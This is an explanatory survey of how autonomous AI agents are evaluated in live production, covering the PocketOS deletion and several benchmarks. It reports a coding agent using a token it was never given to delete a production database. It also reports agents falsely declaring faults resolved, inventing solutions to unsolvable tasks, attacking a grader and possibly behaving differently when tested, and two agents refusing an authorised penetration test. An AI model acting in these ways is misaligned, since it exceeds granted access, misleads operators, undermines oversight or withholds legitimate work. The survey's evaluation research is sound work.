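# Evaluating autonomous AI agents in live production environments

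## What is being evaluated: agents, tools and production systems

An autonomous AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, which turn its outputs into actions on other systems, such as restarting a server, editing a database or placing an order. Many companies now give agents access to systems their customers depend on. Evaluating an agent means finding out, before and after it gets that access, what work it completes and what damage it does. Evaluators borrow methods from software testing, reliability engineering and the statistics of rare events. Their work differs from chatbot testing mainly in that an agent's wrong command takes effect immediately, while a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until someone acts on it.

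### Terms and a running example

The model only produces text. The harness is the software around it, which supplies prompts, tools, memory and permissions and retries failed steps. The harness runs the model in a loop. On each turn, it sends the model the task and the history so far, and the model returns either a message or a request to use a tool. If the permissions allow it, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the history. An episode is one run of this loop on one task, from the initial instruction until the loop stops, and the trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations, reasoning and tool calls within it. The production environment is the live system, with real users and real data. Developers usually keep a separate copy, called staging, where they try out changes.

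In a hypothetical example, a company runs a cloud-operations agent that handles 1,000 support tickets a week, or about 52,000 a year. Each ticket is one episode, and a typical ticket is about a slow service or a full disk. The agent is allowed to restart, reconfigure and delete resources such as servers and storage volumes. It needs permission to delete because much of the work is clearing out abandoned disks and stale servers. The company's one absolute rule is that the agent must never irreversibly destroy customer data. Any breach of that rule is a harmful event, meaning an outcome that the operator has defined in advance as unacceptable.

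### The PocketOS deletion and the system under test

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental businesses use for reservations and payments. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud hosting company, hosted the database. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account. The agent was working on a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch. It looked for another credential, found an access token in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to send Railway a single request to delete a storage volume. The volume, which was deleted in nine seconds, held both the production data and the backups PocketOS relied on.

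When Crane posted that three months of bookings were gone, no one had yet recovered the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, for ABC News, that Railway had restored everything by Sunday, about 30 minutes after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane. Leib wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists Anysphere and Anthropic as the developers.

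Crane wrote that every Railway token effectively gave full access. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both accounts agree that the token used had full access to the account and that Railway's programming interface (API) carried out the deletion immediately, with no undo. The same deletion through Railway's web dashboard could have been reversed within 48 hours.

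To catch this, a test would probably have needed to include the token and the hosting company's API. An exam of the model on coding problems would not have contained a stray token. A test of the written instructions might also have missed the problem, because the rule against destructive commands that the agent later quoted to Crane concerned git, a tool for managing versions of code, and didn't specifically mention a hosting company's API. If the token had covered only web domains, as Crane intended when he created it, the API would have rejected the request and the agent would have had to try something else. A week later, the same deletion could have been undone without any change to the model, because Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through the API now stay reversible for 48 hours.

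An evaluation therefore tests the model, the harness, the permissions and the surrounding system together. If any one of them changes, earlier results are at best indirect evidence about the new combination. Suppose the invented cloud company shortens its backup retention from 30 days to 7. More of the agent's deletions become irreversible, even though the agent itself hasn't changed, and last month's test results no longer describe the running system.

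Upgrading the model has the same effect. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports, from interviews with 20 teams whose agents serve real users, that harnesses, prompts and evaluations become fitted to one particular model. A newer model can then break a workflow, and at least one team keeps old models running alongside new ones for that reason. The paper adopts the engineering definition of reliability, the probability of running without failure for a stated period in a stated environment, so reliability depends on the environment by definition.

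Permissions need particular scrutiny because an agent may be able to obtain more of them than its operator meant to grant. When critics told Crane that he had given the agent too much access, he answered, as Information Age reported, "Didn't give it access, it found it." A test environment cleared of stray credentials would lack the condition that made the deletion possible. A tool's behaviour can also depend on who calls it. Railway now documents a file-deletion command that will not run when an AI agent invokes it, so testing the command by hand does not show how it behaves for an agent.

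According to Crane, Cooper's first public reply to the news included the words "We have evals for this." Abdelwahab describes tests that run continuously against Railway's built-in agent, which works from a fixed list of tools and holds destructive steps for a user's review. Cursor was a different agent and called the API directly, so if Cooper meant these tests, they could all have passed that Friday.

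Crane also asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the rules it had broken, which he called a confession. This is weak evidence about the cause. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, from a history that already includes the accusation, and the explanation may not match what led to the command. The logged tool calls are much better evidence of what the agent did, but they don't show why it did it either.

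### Four questions behind one score

Benchmarks often report a single number, the share of tasks completed. For an agent with access to production, that number runs together four questions:

- Can the agent do the task at all?
- How often does it succeed?
- How often does it cause a harmful event?
- How bad is the worst event?

One success in a handful of attempts is enough to show that an agent can do a task, which is what a developer wants to know when deciding whether to build it. Estimating how often the agent succeeds takes repeated attempts on a mix of tickets that matches what arrives in production. If the cloud-operations agent resolves 97% of its 1,000 weekly tickets, staff must handle the other 30, and whether that is acceptable is a business decision.

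The rate of harmful events needs to be measured separately from the success rate, because an agent can resolve a ticket and still cause harm. Suppose the agent answers a full-disk ticket by deleting a volume that held a customer's only copy of its records. The disk has space again and the service responds, so an automatic check marks the ticket as resolved and counts it as a success. Most of the 30 failures, by contrast, may be harmless, with the agent giving up and handing the ticket to a person. Under the company's rule, an agent that resolves 99% of tickets but destroys data once a month is worse than one that resolves 95% and never destroys data.

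The rates that matter here are also far smaller than those a benchmark usually measures. At 52,000 tickets a year, an agent that causes one harmful event per 10,000 tickets would cause about five a year, while an agent that causes one per million would cause about one every 19 years. A 500-ticket benchmark could hardly distinguish the two, because even the first agent would have about a 95% chance of finishing it without a harmful event.

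The severity of an agent's mistake depends heavily on how much a single action can affect, which engineers call the blast radius. Two agents might delete the wrong volume equally often, but the risk is much greater for the agent whose volume holds everybody's records and backups than for the one whose volume holds a single customer's scratch files. Evaluators can therefore learn much about how bad a failure could be by examining storage, backups and permissions, and they can do a lot of that without running the agent.

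Harmful events also need a careful definition. PocketOS got its data back, so the deletion would not count as a harmful event under the invented company's rule. On the Saturday it would have looked like a clear case, because renters were arriving to collect cars, the rental businesses had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. An operator needs to decide in advance when to judge whether a loss is irreversible, and probably needs a second category for serious disruption that someone eventually repairs.

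Counting also requires that someone has established the cause. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported, citing unnamed sources, that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased a fully edited season of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before its premiere. In *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, Örn (2026) relayed the claim on 14 October and noted that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but knew nothing of any AI involvement. Five days later, in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, Priestley (2026) reported that TV4's own investigation had found that a person deleted the show by mistake, a backup failed, and AI had no part in it. The raw footage survives, but recutting it has pushed the premiere into 2027.

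TV4 has an interest in how the story is told, but its account comes from an investigation and a named executive, and the public evidence supports it better than the competing account. A count of agent accidents based on that week's headlines would have included a false one. The case is still a useful reminder that people also delete finished work. Whether an agent is too dangerous for a job depends partly on how often the staff it replaces would have done the same damage, and few operators are likely to know that rate.

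### How companies evaluate deployed agents

Pan and colleagues provide the best available picture of current practice. They conducted 20 interviews, covering 14 agents in production and 6 in pilot use. They also collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents and focused on the 86 from people whose systems had reached production or a pilot. Only 39% of those asked compared their agent with a non-agentic alternative, such as existing software or human staff, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed.

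Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no formal benchmark, meaning a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which give two versions to different groups of users and compare the results. The other five built their own benchmarks, one from scratch with answers labelled by experts and four from existing material such as test cases, logs and support tickets. The work of building a benchmark partly explains why so few teams had one. Teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labelling data, and teams that customise an agent for each client found that no standard set of tasks fitted.

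Among survey respondents, who could name more than one evaluation method, 74% named human review, 52% model judges and 42% fixed rules. A model judge is a second language model that scores the agent's output. In every interviewed team that used one, the judge also rated its confidence in each score, and experts reviewed the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Without the random sample, the teams would miss responses that the judge scored wrongly but with high confidence.

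The 74% figure partly reflects how little autonomy these agents had. Among the deployed systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. In several of the interviewed companies, the agent only proposed an action for an engineer to carry out, or could read the production system but not write to it. Reviewing the output of such an agent both evaluates it and prevents accidents. The survey offers less guidance than its headline figures suggest for an agent like the cloud-operations one, which deletes things by itself. The methods it lists also deal mostly with whether an output was correct, which is hard to judge when feedback arrives late. One team building an agent for insurance approvals learned of errors only through their consequences, such as financial losses or delays for patients.

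Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample has limits. They found respondents through events connected with Berkeley, an online course, an industry meetup and professional networks, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. The interviews exclude companies whose policies forbade them, and those companies may well test differently. All the answers are self-reported, and no one audited the systems they describe. Only 31 people answered the question about evaluation methods, so the 74% represents 23 people. Even if a sample of that size were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. Pan and colleagues ask readers not to treat the figures as fixed estimates of prevalence.

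The study is also quickly becoming outdated. It ran from April to November 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. By April 2026, PocketOS's agent was running Opus 4.6.

### Where evidence can come from

The operator of the cloud-operations agent has five sources of evidence to draw on:

- Tests in a replica, a working copy of the production system that testers can damage and reset without cost to users.
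- Tests on the real system, where the data, the load and the forgotten credentials are genuine and any damage is too.
- Replay, in which the operator runs a new agent or a new rule on the recorded inputs of past production work.
- Monitoring after deployment, in which a rule, a model or a person examines trajectories and flags trouble, sometimes backed by a gate that can stop an action before it takes effect.
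- Staged release, in which a new version first receives a small share of real traffic, known as a canary, and the operator restores the old version if problems appear.

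## Tests in working copies of cloud and enterprise systems

Most public tests in replicas concern site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping an online service running and repairing it when it breaks. These tests use fault injection, in which testers break a working system in a recorded way and then observe how the agent responds.

### How a replica test works

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, offer 90 problems that all follow roughly the same steps:

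1. The testers deploy a real application on a cluster, a group of machines on which software called Kubernetes starts, connects and restarts the application's parts. One of the applications, Train Ticket, is a railway-booking site made up of 41 services.
2. A load generator sends the application a steady stream of requests, as users would.
3. An injector introduces a fault with a known cause. It might give one service the wrong network port, so that the others can no longer reach it.
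4. The agent receives telemetry (performance metrics, logs and traces of individual requests) and tools that can change the cluster. It has 30 minutes to diagnose the fault and repair it.
5. One grader compares the diagnosis with the known cause, and another checks whether the fault has gone and the service has recovered.

The injected fault has to be something an agent can repair. Some older tools only create symptoms, such as dropped network packets, which continue until the tool is switched off. In two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, the agent could find the injector running in the cluster and disable it. SREGym hides its injector and mostly plants real defects, such as a wrong setting or faulty code.

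Clark and colleagues ran each agent three times on every problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made the most correct diagnoses (72.6%), and Stratus, a research agent designed for SRE, made the most successful repairs (78.5%). Both used the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code also had the highest rate of correct diagnosis and successful repair in the same run, at 60.7%. That rate fell to 53.7% when the testers added noise, meaning brief unrelated disturbances such as a process that crashes and recovers by itself. Agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly they found, which was sometimes the noise.

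Thirteen of the problems involve kinds of failure that the earlier benchmarks lacked. On these, Claude Code's combined rate was only 28.2% without noise. It was higher with noise (48.7%), probably by chance, because there are so few problems. In one of the thirteen, the disk intermittently returned read errors. Claude Code and Stratus blamed the application in every run, and neither proposed checking the disk.

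### Running replicas and frozen snapshots

The same fault in a running replica can be severe in one run and mild in the next, depending on load and retries, so part of the difference between two agents' scores may come from the replica. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) remove that variation in *Cloud-OpsBench* by recording each incident. They inject a fault into a live cluster, confirm that it has the intended effect, run twelve diagnostic tools over the cluster's components and store the outputs. An agent tested later chooses its own queries and receives the stored outputs. Each case has an average of 599 outputs for the smaller of two applications and 1,708 for the larger. Every agent therefore investigates the same incident, and nobody has to rebuild a cluster between runs.

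An agent working from a snapshot can't repair anything. It can't restart a service and see whether the errors stop, and a query outside the stored set returns an error or nothing. Clark and colleagues object that a snapshot reduces troubleshooting to sorting through logs. That seems too harsh if the aim is to compare how well agents diagnose problems, but a snapshot does leave out repairs, the part of the job that can do harm. Passing all 754 Cloud-OpsBench cases would not show whether an agent destroys data.

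Freezing the incident also lets Wang and colleagues grade the investigation as well as the answer. For each case they list the facts an agent would have to observe to justify the correct diagnosis. GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis without collecting all of those facts in 33.1% of cases on the smaller application. In one case an agent correctly reported that a product-catalogue service contained an artificial delay. It had seen response times jump from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, but it never opened the source code, which contained a three-second pause. When the researchers checked 100 such investigations by hand, they judged that 95% were indeed incomplete. An agent that guesses correctly from a symptom still counts as accurate, and with write access it might change something it has never looked at.

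In the main comparison, GLM-5.1 had the highest accuracy on the smaller application, at 78%, and GPT-5 had the highest on the larger, at 68%. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so these scores are a poor guide to current models. Scores also depend on how strict the grading is. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.7 led ITBench-AA, another diagnosis test on recorded evidence, with only 47%. That test deducts marks when an agent names extra causes alongside the right one.

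### Stricter grading of a single repair

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) returns to running systems and focuses on whether a repair lasts. Its 20 tasks use an online shop, a business-management system and a chat system modelled on Slack. The agent has one hour and narrow permissions. Once it says it has finished, the testers stop it and keep traffic flowing for three minutes while they measure errors and delays. They also restart the affected service or trigger the fault again, and check that protected data is intact and that the agent changed only what the task allowed. The agent must pass every check. For each task, the researchers confirm that a scripted correct repair passes and that doing nothing fails.

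These results, from autumn 2026, are the most recent of the group. Over 3,000 episodes with ten models, GPT-6 Astra passed 59%, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44%, averaged over all reasoning settings. The ranking is uncertain because there were only 20 tasks, and the 95% interval for Astra is 43% to 74%. The paper reports 64.3% for its best single configuration, but its task-by-task chart shows 60% for Astra's best setting. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the pass rate by about 5 percentage points and more than doubled the cost.

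In 1,638 episodes the agent carried out every step of the reference repair, yet only 59% of those episodes passed. In about half of the failed ones, the only problem was that the service had not recovered, often because the agent stopped while a backlog or damaged records remained. Most of the others failed a safety check. For example, some agents fixed a database connection limit and then raised it above the allowed maximum.

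In 782 of the 1,948 failed episodes, the agent's change was in place when the agent declared success but didn't survive a restart or the next trigger. A grader that checked only at that moment would probably have passed some of these episodes. Clark and colleagues give a cruder example from ITBench, where a script that does nothing but restart the application's parts repeatedly can "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems by clearing the alert.

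An agent's own report cannot replace these checks. Fu and colleagues built a variant of one task in which an outside process restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 episodes, the agent reported that the fault was resolved, each time after a test that happened to succeed before the fault returned. All 11 episodes failed the checks on the running system.

### Continuous operation

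SREGym and Incident-Arena both start the agent on a fresh system and tell it that something is wrong. An on-call engineer has to work that out from a stream of alerts, often while dealing with another problem. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents under those conditions.

They run three applications and draw faults from a catalogue of 700. Each run injects about sixty faults over an hour, at a rate that rises fourfold, then continues for half an hour with no new ones. On average, about six faults are active at once. The test software removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes. The harness wakes the agent every two minutes, gives it all the alerts so far and its own saved notes, and allows it 110 seconds to work. The agent is never told when a fault begins.

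For each fault, the score gives credit for three stages in order:

- *a* is 1 if the agent correctly groups the fault's alerts into an incident.
- *b* is 1 if it names both the right service and the faulty part.
- *c* is 1 if its action repairs the fault before the test software removes it.

Each is otherwise 0. A fourth value, *d*, is 1 if the agent attempts a forbidden operation at any point in the run. The score is then:

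**Score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × the average over all faults of (a + ab + abc)/3**

Suppose a run has four faults. The agent groups the alerts for one fault, locates it and repairs it, which earns 1. It groups the alerts for another but blames the wrong part, which earns 1/3, and it misses the other two. The average across the four faults is 1/3, so the score is 33.3. If the agent had also tried once to read a protected secret, the score would halve to 16.7, even if the system had blocked the attempt.

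The formula allows an agent to score well without fixing much. Perfect sorting of alerts earns 33.3 points, and perfect diagnosis brings the total to 66.7 with nothing repaired. Keep-agent, which combines fixed rules for grouping alerts with one call to the model Kimi K2.5 each time it wakes, scored highest, at 41.3. It repaired 1.7% of faults, and no method repaired more than 2.4%. A lookup table that uses no AI and matches each type of alert to a scripted action came second, with 33.5.

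Tian and colleagues also ask whether users would have been better off without the agent. They count the requests that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds, then divide by the same count from a run with the same faults and no agent. A result of 50% means the agent halved the number of these requests, and a result above 100% means it increased the number. With Kimi K2.5, four of the nine AI methods scored between 124% and 151%.

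This baseline is a good idea, but the measurements look noisy. One agent, ORBIT, never acted, so it should have scored 100%, but it scored 92.8% with one model and 98.6% with the other. Another, OpsMem, acted only five times in three runs with Kimi K2.5 and scored 124.3%. Each comparison uses a single no-agent recording, and several recordings would show how much the count varies by chance.

Another measure, intervention risk, is the share of actions that reached beyond the services affected by the incident or broke an explicit rule. If an agent carries out ten actions, two of them out of scope, and attempts one forbidden operation, its risk is 3/11, or 27%. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates reasoning with tool calls, had the highest values, at 22% with Kimi K2.5 and 35% with GPT-5.6 Luna. No agent attempted a forbidden operation. The measure doesn't reflect how much harm an agent does,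 because it counts a needless restart the same as a far more damaging action.

### Why the scores are so far apart

SRE-Marathon's 41.3 and SREGym's 78.5% are not on the same scale. The repair rates are easier to compare:

| | SREGym (Clark and colleagues) | Incident-Arena (Fu and colleagues) | SRE-Marathon (Tian and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results from | May 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
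| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and eight others | Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Time to repair | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 4 to 12 minutes per fault |
| Best repair rate | 78.5% | 59% (averaged over settings) | 2.4% |

Weaker models account for some of the gap. Tian and colleagues deliberately chose cheap models and say that neither is the most capable available, so their scores don't show what the strongest agents could do. Kimi K2.5 was tested on both benchmarks, which allows a rough comparison. It repaired about 40% of problems in SREGym and at most 2.3% of faults in SRE-Marathon. The harnesses differed, but most of that drop probably comes from the design of the test.

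The most likely reason is time. In SREGym, Claude Code took nearly 12 minutes on average to finish a repair, counting runs that timed out as 30 minutes. The longest faults in SRE-Marathon last about that long. In one SRE-Marathon run, Claude Code identified the right service, then tried two configuration changes that didn't help and a patch that the system rejected. It reached the correct remedy two minutes before the fault disappeared, which was too late to count.

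Overlapping faults also make the job harder. Between 39% and 76% of alerts, depending on the application, could have come from more than one active fault. ReAct repaired 50% of faults in short runs with five faults, 18% in short runs with ten, and 0.6% in the full marathon. The short runs differed from the marathon in other ways, including keeping every fault active until the end, so Tian and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a controlled measurement of the effect of load.

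The diagnosis scores differ partly because of how they are graded. SREGym uses a model to grade each diagnosis on nine yes-or-no questions, and the model agreed with a human expert on 95% of a sample. SRE-Marathon requires an exact match with a list of accepted names, so a correct diagnosis that is worded differently scores zero.

Neither repair rate predicts how well the cloud-operations agent will do in production. A real fault doesn't disappear after ten minutes, so a slow agent might still repair it, though with more harm to users. The agent also won't usually have a whole system to itself and one clearly announced problem.

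### Enterprise work outside cloud operations

For office work, testers usually copy a company's documents instead of its running systems. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 94 tasks from seven companies, covering hiring, finance, procurement, software, healthcare and technology research. The researchers spent about a month with each company, watching how the work was done and choosing a self-contained piece of it. One company first asked for Word documents to be converted into a data format, but meetings showed that the job also involved working out the phases of a clinical trial and the rules that trigger each form. The researchers kept the tasks as vague as the original requests because working out unstated requirements is part of the job.

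Grading varies by task. In one hiring task, the agent picks the best six of 24 CVs and is graded against the company's real interview decisions. A program checks whether a procurement plan meets its constraints at the lowest cost, and an automated browser clicks through the apps that agents build. Claude Opus 4.6 is the model judge for investment and research reports. On average, a task combines 2.8 kinds of check.

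The best result was 64.41 out of 100, for Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code. This is an average of partial marks, so it doesn't mean the agent completed 64% of the tasks. The same model scored 53.45 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. GPT-5.2 scored 39.47 in Claude Code and 54.91 in GitHub Copilot. Changing only the harness changed Opus 4.6's score by about 11 points and GPT-5.2's by about 15. The models tested are well behind those in Incident-Arena.

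The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, is also the top-scoring model, and models are known to favour their own output. That can't explain its whole lead, since it also came first in procurement, where a program checks the core tasks. In hiring, no agent scored above 39. If the company in the CV task also shortlisted six people, picking six at random would score about 25, so the agents did only a little better than chance at matching its decisions. Those decisions may be hard to predict from a CV.

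AlphaEval measures the quality of work much better than it measures damage. The agents work on files in a sandbox, so a bad purchasing plan lowers the score but doesn't lead to a real order. When a procurement problem had no solution, most agents invented one instead of saying so. That finding does bear on harm, because an agent with authority to buy things might have ordered the parts.

### From the replica to production

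Even if the cloud-operations agent did well on all of these tests, the company would still have good reasons to think it might one day destroy customer data.

In these tests, the testers decide what the agent can reach. SRE-Marathon offers 19 tools, none of which deletes a storage volume, and Incident-Arena blocks most of the internet. These limits keep the tests safe and the scores easy to interpret, but they also rule out an accident like the one at PocketOS. SREGym allows much broader commands, but according to Fu and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, it doesn't check for collateral damage.

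Test data is also tidier than real data. The hard part of the cloud agent's disk cleanup is telling abandoned disks from those that hold a rarely active customer's only records. A replica filled with generated data contains such cases only if someone thinks to create them, and the same is true of faults. Tian and colleagues include a fault in their catalogue only if they can undo it, and they base their mix of fault types on one cloud provider's serious incidents from 2020 and 2021.

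The rate of faults is also artificial, so the company can't use a test score directly as a weekly accident rate. Suppose every replica episode contains a fault, and the agent makes a harmful change in 2% of them. If 50 of the company's 1,000 weekly tickets involve a similar fault, the test result suggests about one harmful change a week from those 50 but gives no estimate for the other 950. Nearly all the tests on live systems that Fu and colleagues compared lack cases where the right response is to change nothing. This could matter a great deal, because in SRE-Marathon nearly half of Keep-agent's actions with Kimi K2.5 touched services that had no active fault.

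Graders can also miss damage. A check that the service is running will not detect deleted records, as with the full-disk ticket. Incident-Arena checks for damage to protected data, but only in the places its designers listed and within minutes of the repair. Agents can also attack a grader. In an early version of Incident-Arena that lacked instructions for submitting the work, Claude Opus 5 ran its own code on the grading machine. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently.

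The main reply to these objections is that only working copies let testers repeat a destructive failure hundreds of times while knowing its cause. Fu and colleagues ran each of their tasks 150 times, which is more often than any company would break its live system. Model fees averaged about $1 to $6 per episode, depending on the model. In production, people can dispute the cause of even a single accident, as they did with the deleted Swedish television series. A replica also shows what would have happened with no agent, or with a person in its place. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a test on live databases in which human administrators made safe repairs in 93.4% of scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

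The reply is strong, but it supports findings of danger better than findings of safety. An agent that destroys data in a replica under realistic permissions can probably do so in production, but if no data is destroyed, the replica may just have lacked the conditions that would have led the agent to destroy it.

The company can narrow that gap by building the conditions it fears into the copy. It could recreate the PocketOS accident by leaving an over-powerful token in an unrelated file, connecting a storage API with no undo, and running a test several hundred times in which the agent hits a credential error. If the agent used the token even twice, the company would have reason to restrict its tokens before going live. If the agent never used it, the company would have learned something about how the agent treats that token in that file, but much less about how it would treat credentials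 the company has forgotten.

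## Tests on the real system

In a live test, the agent acts on a system that other people use. The testers decide beforehand what task to give it, what outcome to measure and when to stop. The system already has things that a replica may lack, such as stray credentials and unusual customers.

Reviewing logs of ordinary use differs from a live test because users chose the tasks and nobody decided in advance what would count as a failure. Suppose the cloud-operations company reviews last month's 4,000 tickets and finds no complaints about lost data. The agent may have deleted nothing important, or the affected customers may not have looked yet. In a live test, the company would choose the tickets first, let the agent handle them, and then check every volume it touched. A canary release can also be a live test if the company sets the measure and the threshold for rolling back before it starts.

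### Blocking the final request on live websites

The obvious problem with testing a shopping agent on a real shop is that it buys things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawBench*, get round this by letting the agent do everything except the last step. They use 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, such as ordering food, booking appointments and applying for jobs. Each task works as follows:

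1. A person completes the task in a recorded browser. The testers note the web request that would commit the order or application, and the fields it must contain.
2. The agent receives the same task in a fresh browser. The site responds as it would to any visitor.
3. Software attached to the browser watches outgoing requests. When one matches the request the testers noted, the software saves its contents and blocks it, so the shop never receives the order.
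4. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares the agent's run and the saved request with the person's, and passes or fails the run. The agent may take a different route if it ends in an equivalent place.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the eight models, passing 33.3% of tasks. Qwen 3.5 passed 26.1% and GPT-5.4 passed 6.5%. There were 68 tasks that no model passed. Each model tried each task once, so the gap between first and second could be due to chance. All eight models are older than the leaders in Incident-Arena. The scores also depend on the harness. In its median run, GPT-5.4 made four tool calls and sent no web requests, so its score mostly shows that it stopped early in this set-up.

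Many of the failures would have done no harm. The researchers read 26 of Sonnet's failed runs and found that the most common problems were anti-bot checks (8 runs) and stopping just before the final submission (7 runs). An agent that stops at the checkout, for example, doesn't order anything. The four runs with the wrong product and the two with invented details are more worrying. The judge passed one of the runs with invented details, in which a form for the charity Make-A-Wish contained a phone number the user never supplied.

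A pass doesn't always mean that the agent tried to place the order. The published scores add up to 215 passes, but the software caught a final request in only 111 of the 1,224 runs, and some of those runs failed. For at least 104 passes, then, the software caught no final request and the judge relied on the recording. These runs presumably passed because the rules allow a pass when something blocks the agent at a permitted point after it has completed all the earlier steps.

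The judge was reliable for Sonnet but not for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers agreed with it on 93% of Sonnet's runs and 85% of GPT-5.4's, but GPT-5.4 failed so often that a judge that marked every run as a failure would have agreed with the reviewers 91% of the time. The judge passed 10 of GPT-5.4's runs and the reviewers passed 13, but they passed none of the same runs, so they disagreed on all 23.

### What the blocked request leaves out

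Zhang and colleagues exclude any workflow whose side effects they can't confine to one request. This rules out real payments with no safe point at which to block them, uncontrolled changes to account settings, and tasks with irreversible intermediate steps. The benchmark therefore provides very little evidence of how much damage an agent would do, because the excluded tasks are the ones where damage could happen before the task ends.

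Most of the cloud-operations agent's work is of the excluded kind. On one disk-cleanup ticket, it might detach one volume, resize another and delete a third, and each change takes effect immediately. The PocketOS deletion was a single request, but it had nothing to do with finishing the task. A person demonstrating the task would never have sent that request, so the testers would not have noted it and the software would not have blocked it.

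Blocking every request of a type that can change data isn't practical. Besides the final requests, the agents sent 177,687 of these, about 145 per run. More than half were for advertising and tracking, and most of the rest were routine page traffic. Zhang and colleagues inspected the 464 whose wording suggested a commitment, such as "submit" or "payment", and found that none had an irreversible effect. However, this inspection would have missed a harmful request with an innocuous name.

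The block also covers only the site the testers expected. Agents that got stuck sometimes switched to another site, and one run that began as a rental application on Zillow ended as a contact message on a different listings site. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the block provides protection for the specified task but does not guarantee that browsing is harmless.

### A penetration test on a university network

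In a penetration test, an organisation invites people to break into its systems so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) reports a Stanford-led study of penetration testing on a large university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. The researchers compared ten professionals with six existing AI agents and their own agent, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns work to sub-agents, and a separate module checks findings before they are submitted. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mixture of models.

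Unlike in ClawBench, nothing intercepted the agents' actions, so safety depended on rules and supervision. The university's disclosure policy protected the testers legally and banned destructive actions. Each tester had an account with a student's permissions and a list of the networks in scope. The researchers defined unsafe activity in advance, including service outages, locked accounts and permanent data loss. A team member watched each agent throughout, while a member of the university's IT staff watched the network. They could end the agent's process, shut down its machine or cut its connection, and each method worked independently. They saw no unsafe or out-of-scope activity, and the university fixed every weakness before publication.

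The score added points for the difficulty and the severity of each valid finding. Three of the existing agents found nothing: Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled early on. The rest compare with the best professional as follows:

| | Rank out of 15 | Score | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 111.4 | 13 of 13 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 95.2 | 9 of 11 |
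| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 53.2 | 6 of 11 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 38.6 | 4 of 7 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 23.6 | 4 of 7 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 19.4 | 4 of 5 |

ARTEMIS did impressively to place second, but it raised far more false alarms than the professionals did. Of the 22 findings from its two versions, 7 were invalid, compared with 2 of the professionals' 71. In one case, it reported a successful login when the server had only sent it back to the login page.

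Lin and colleagues also stress its low cost, $18 an hour compared with about $60 for a professional. But the $18 version came seventh, and the version that came second cost $59 an hour, about as much as a professional. Neither figure includes the cost of the staff who watched the agents, and an organisation that needs someone to watch every session won't save much.

The study gives some evidence that testing agents on a live network can show differences that simpler tests miss. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS and CyAgent scored almost the same on Cybench, a set of self-contained security puzzles (48.6% and 45.9%). On the university network, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 and CyAgent 19.4 with the same model. Lin and colleagues think ARTEMIS helps a model plan and keep working for many hours, which the puzzles hardly require. Since each agent had only one run on the network, some of the gap may be due to luck.

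The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have stopped, so the results don't show how an agent would fare against a defender trying to keep it out. The clean safety record also comes from short runs, always with somebody watching. The two ARTEMIS runs lasted 16 hours each, and the other agents finished much sooner.

### A shop and a café run by agents

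Project Vend has lasted much longer, continuing in various forms since 2025. Its agents run small real businesses. Anthropic began the project with Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents by having them run businesses. In the first phase, which The Decoder described as a month-long experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model had to keep stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy, and it lost money.

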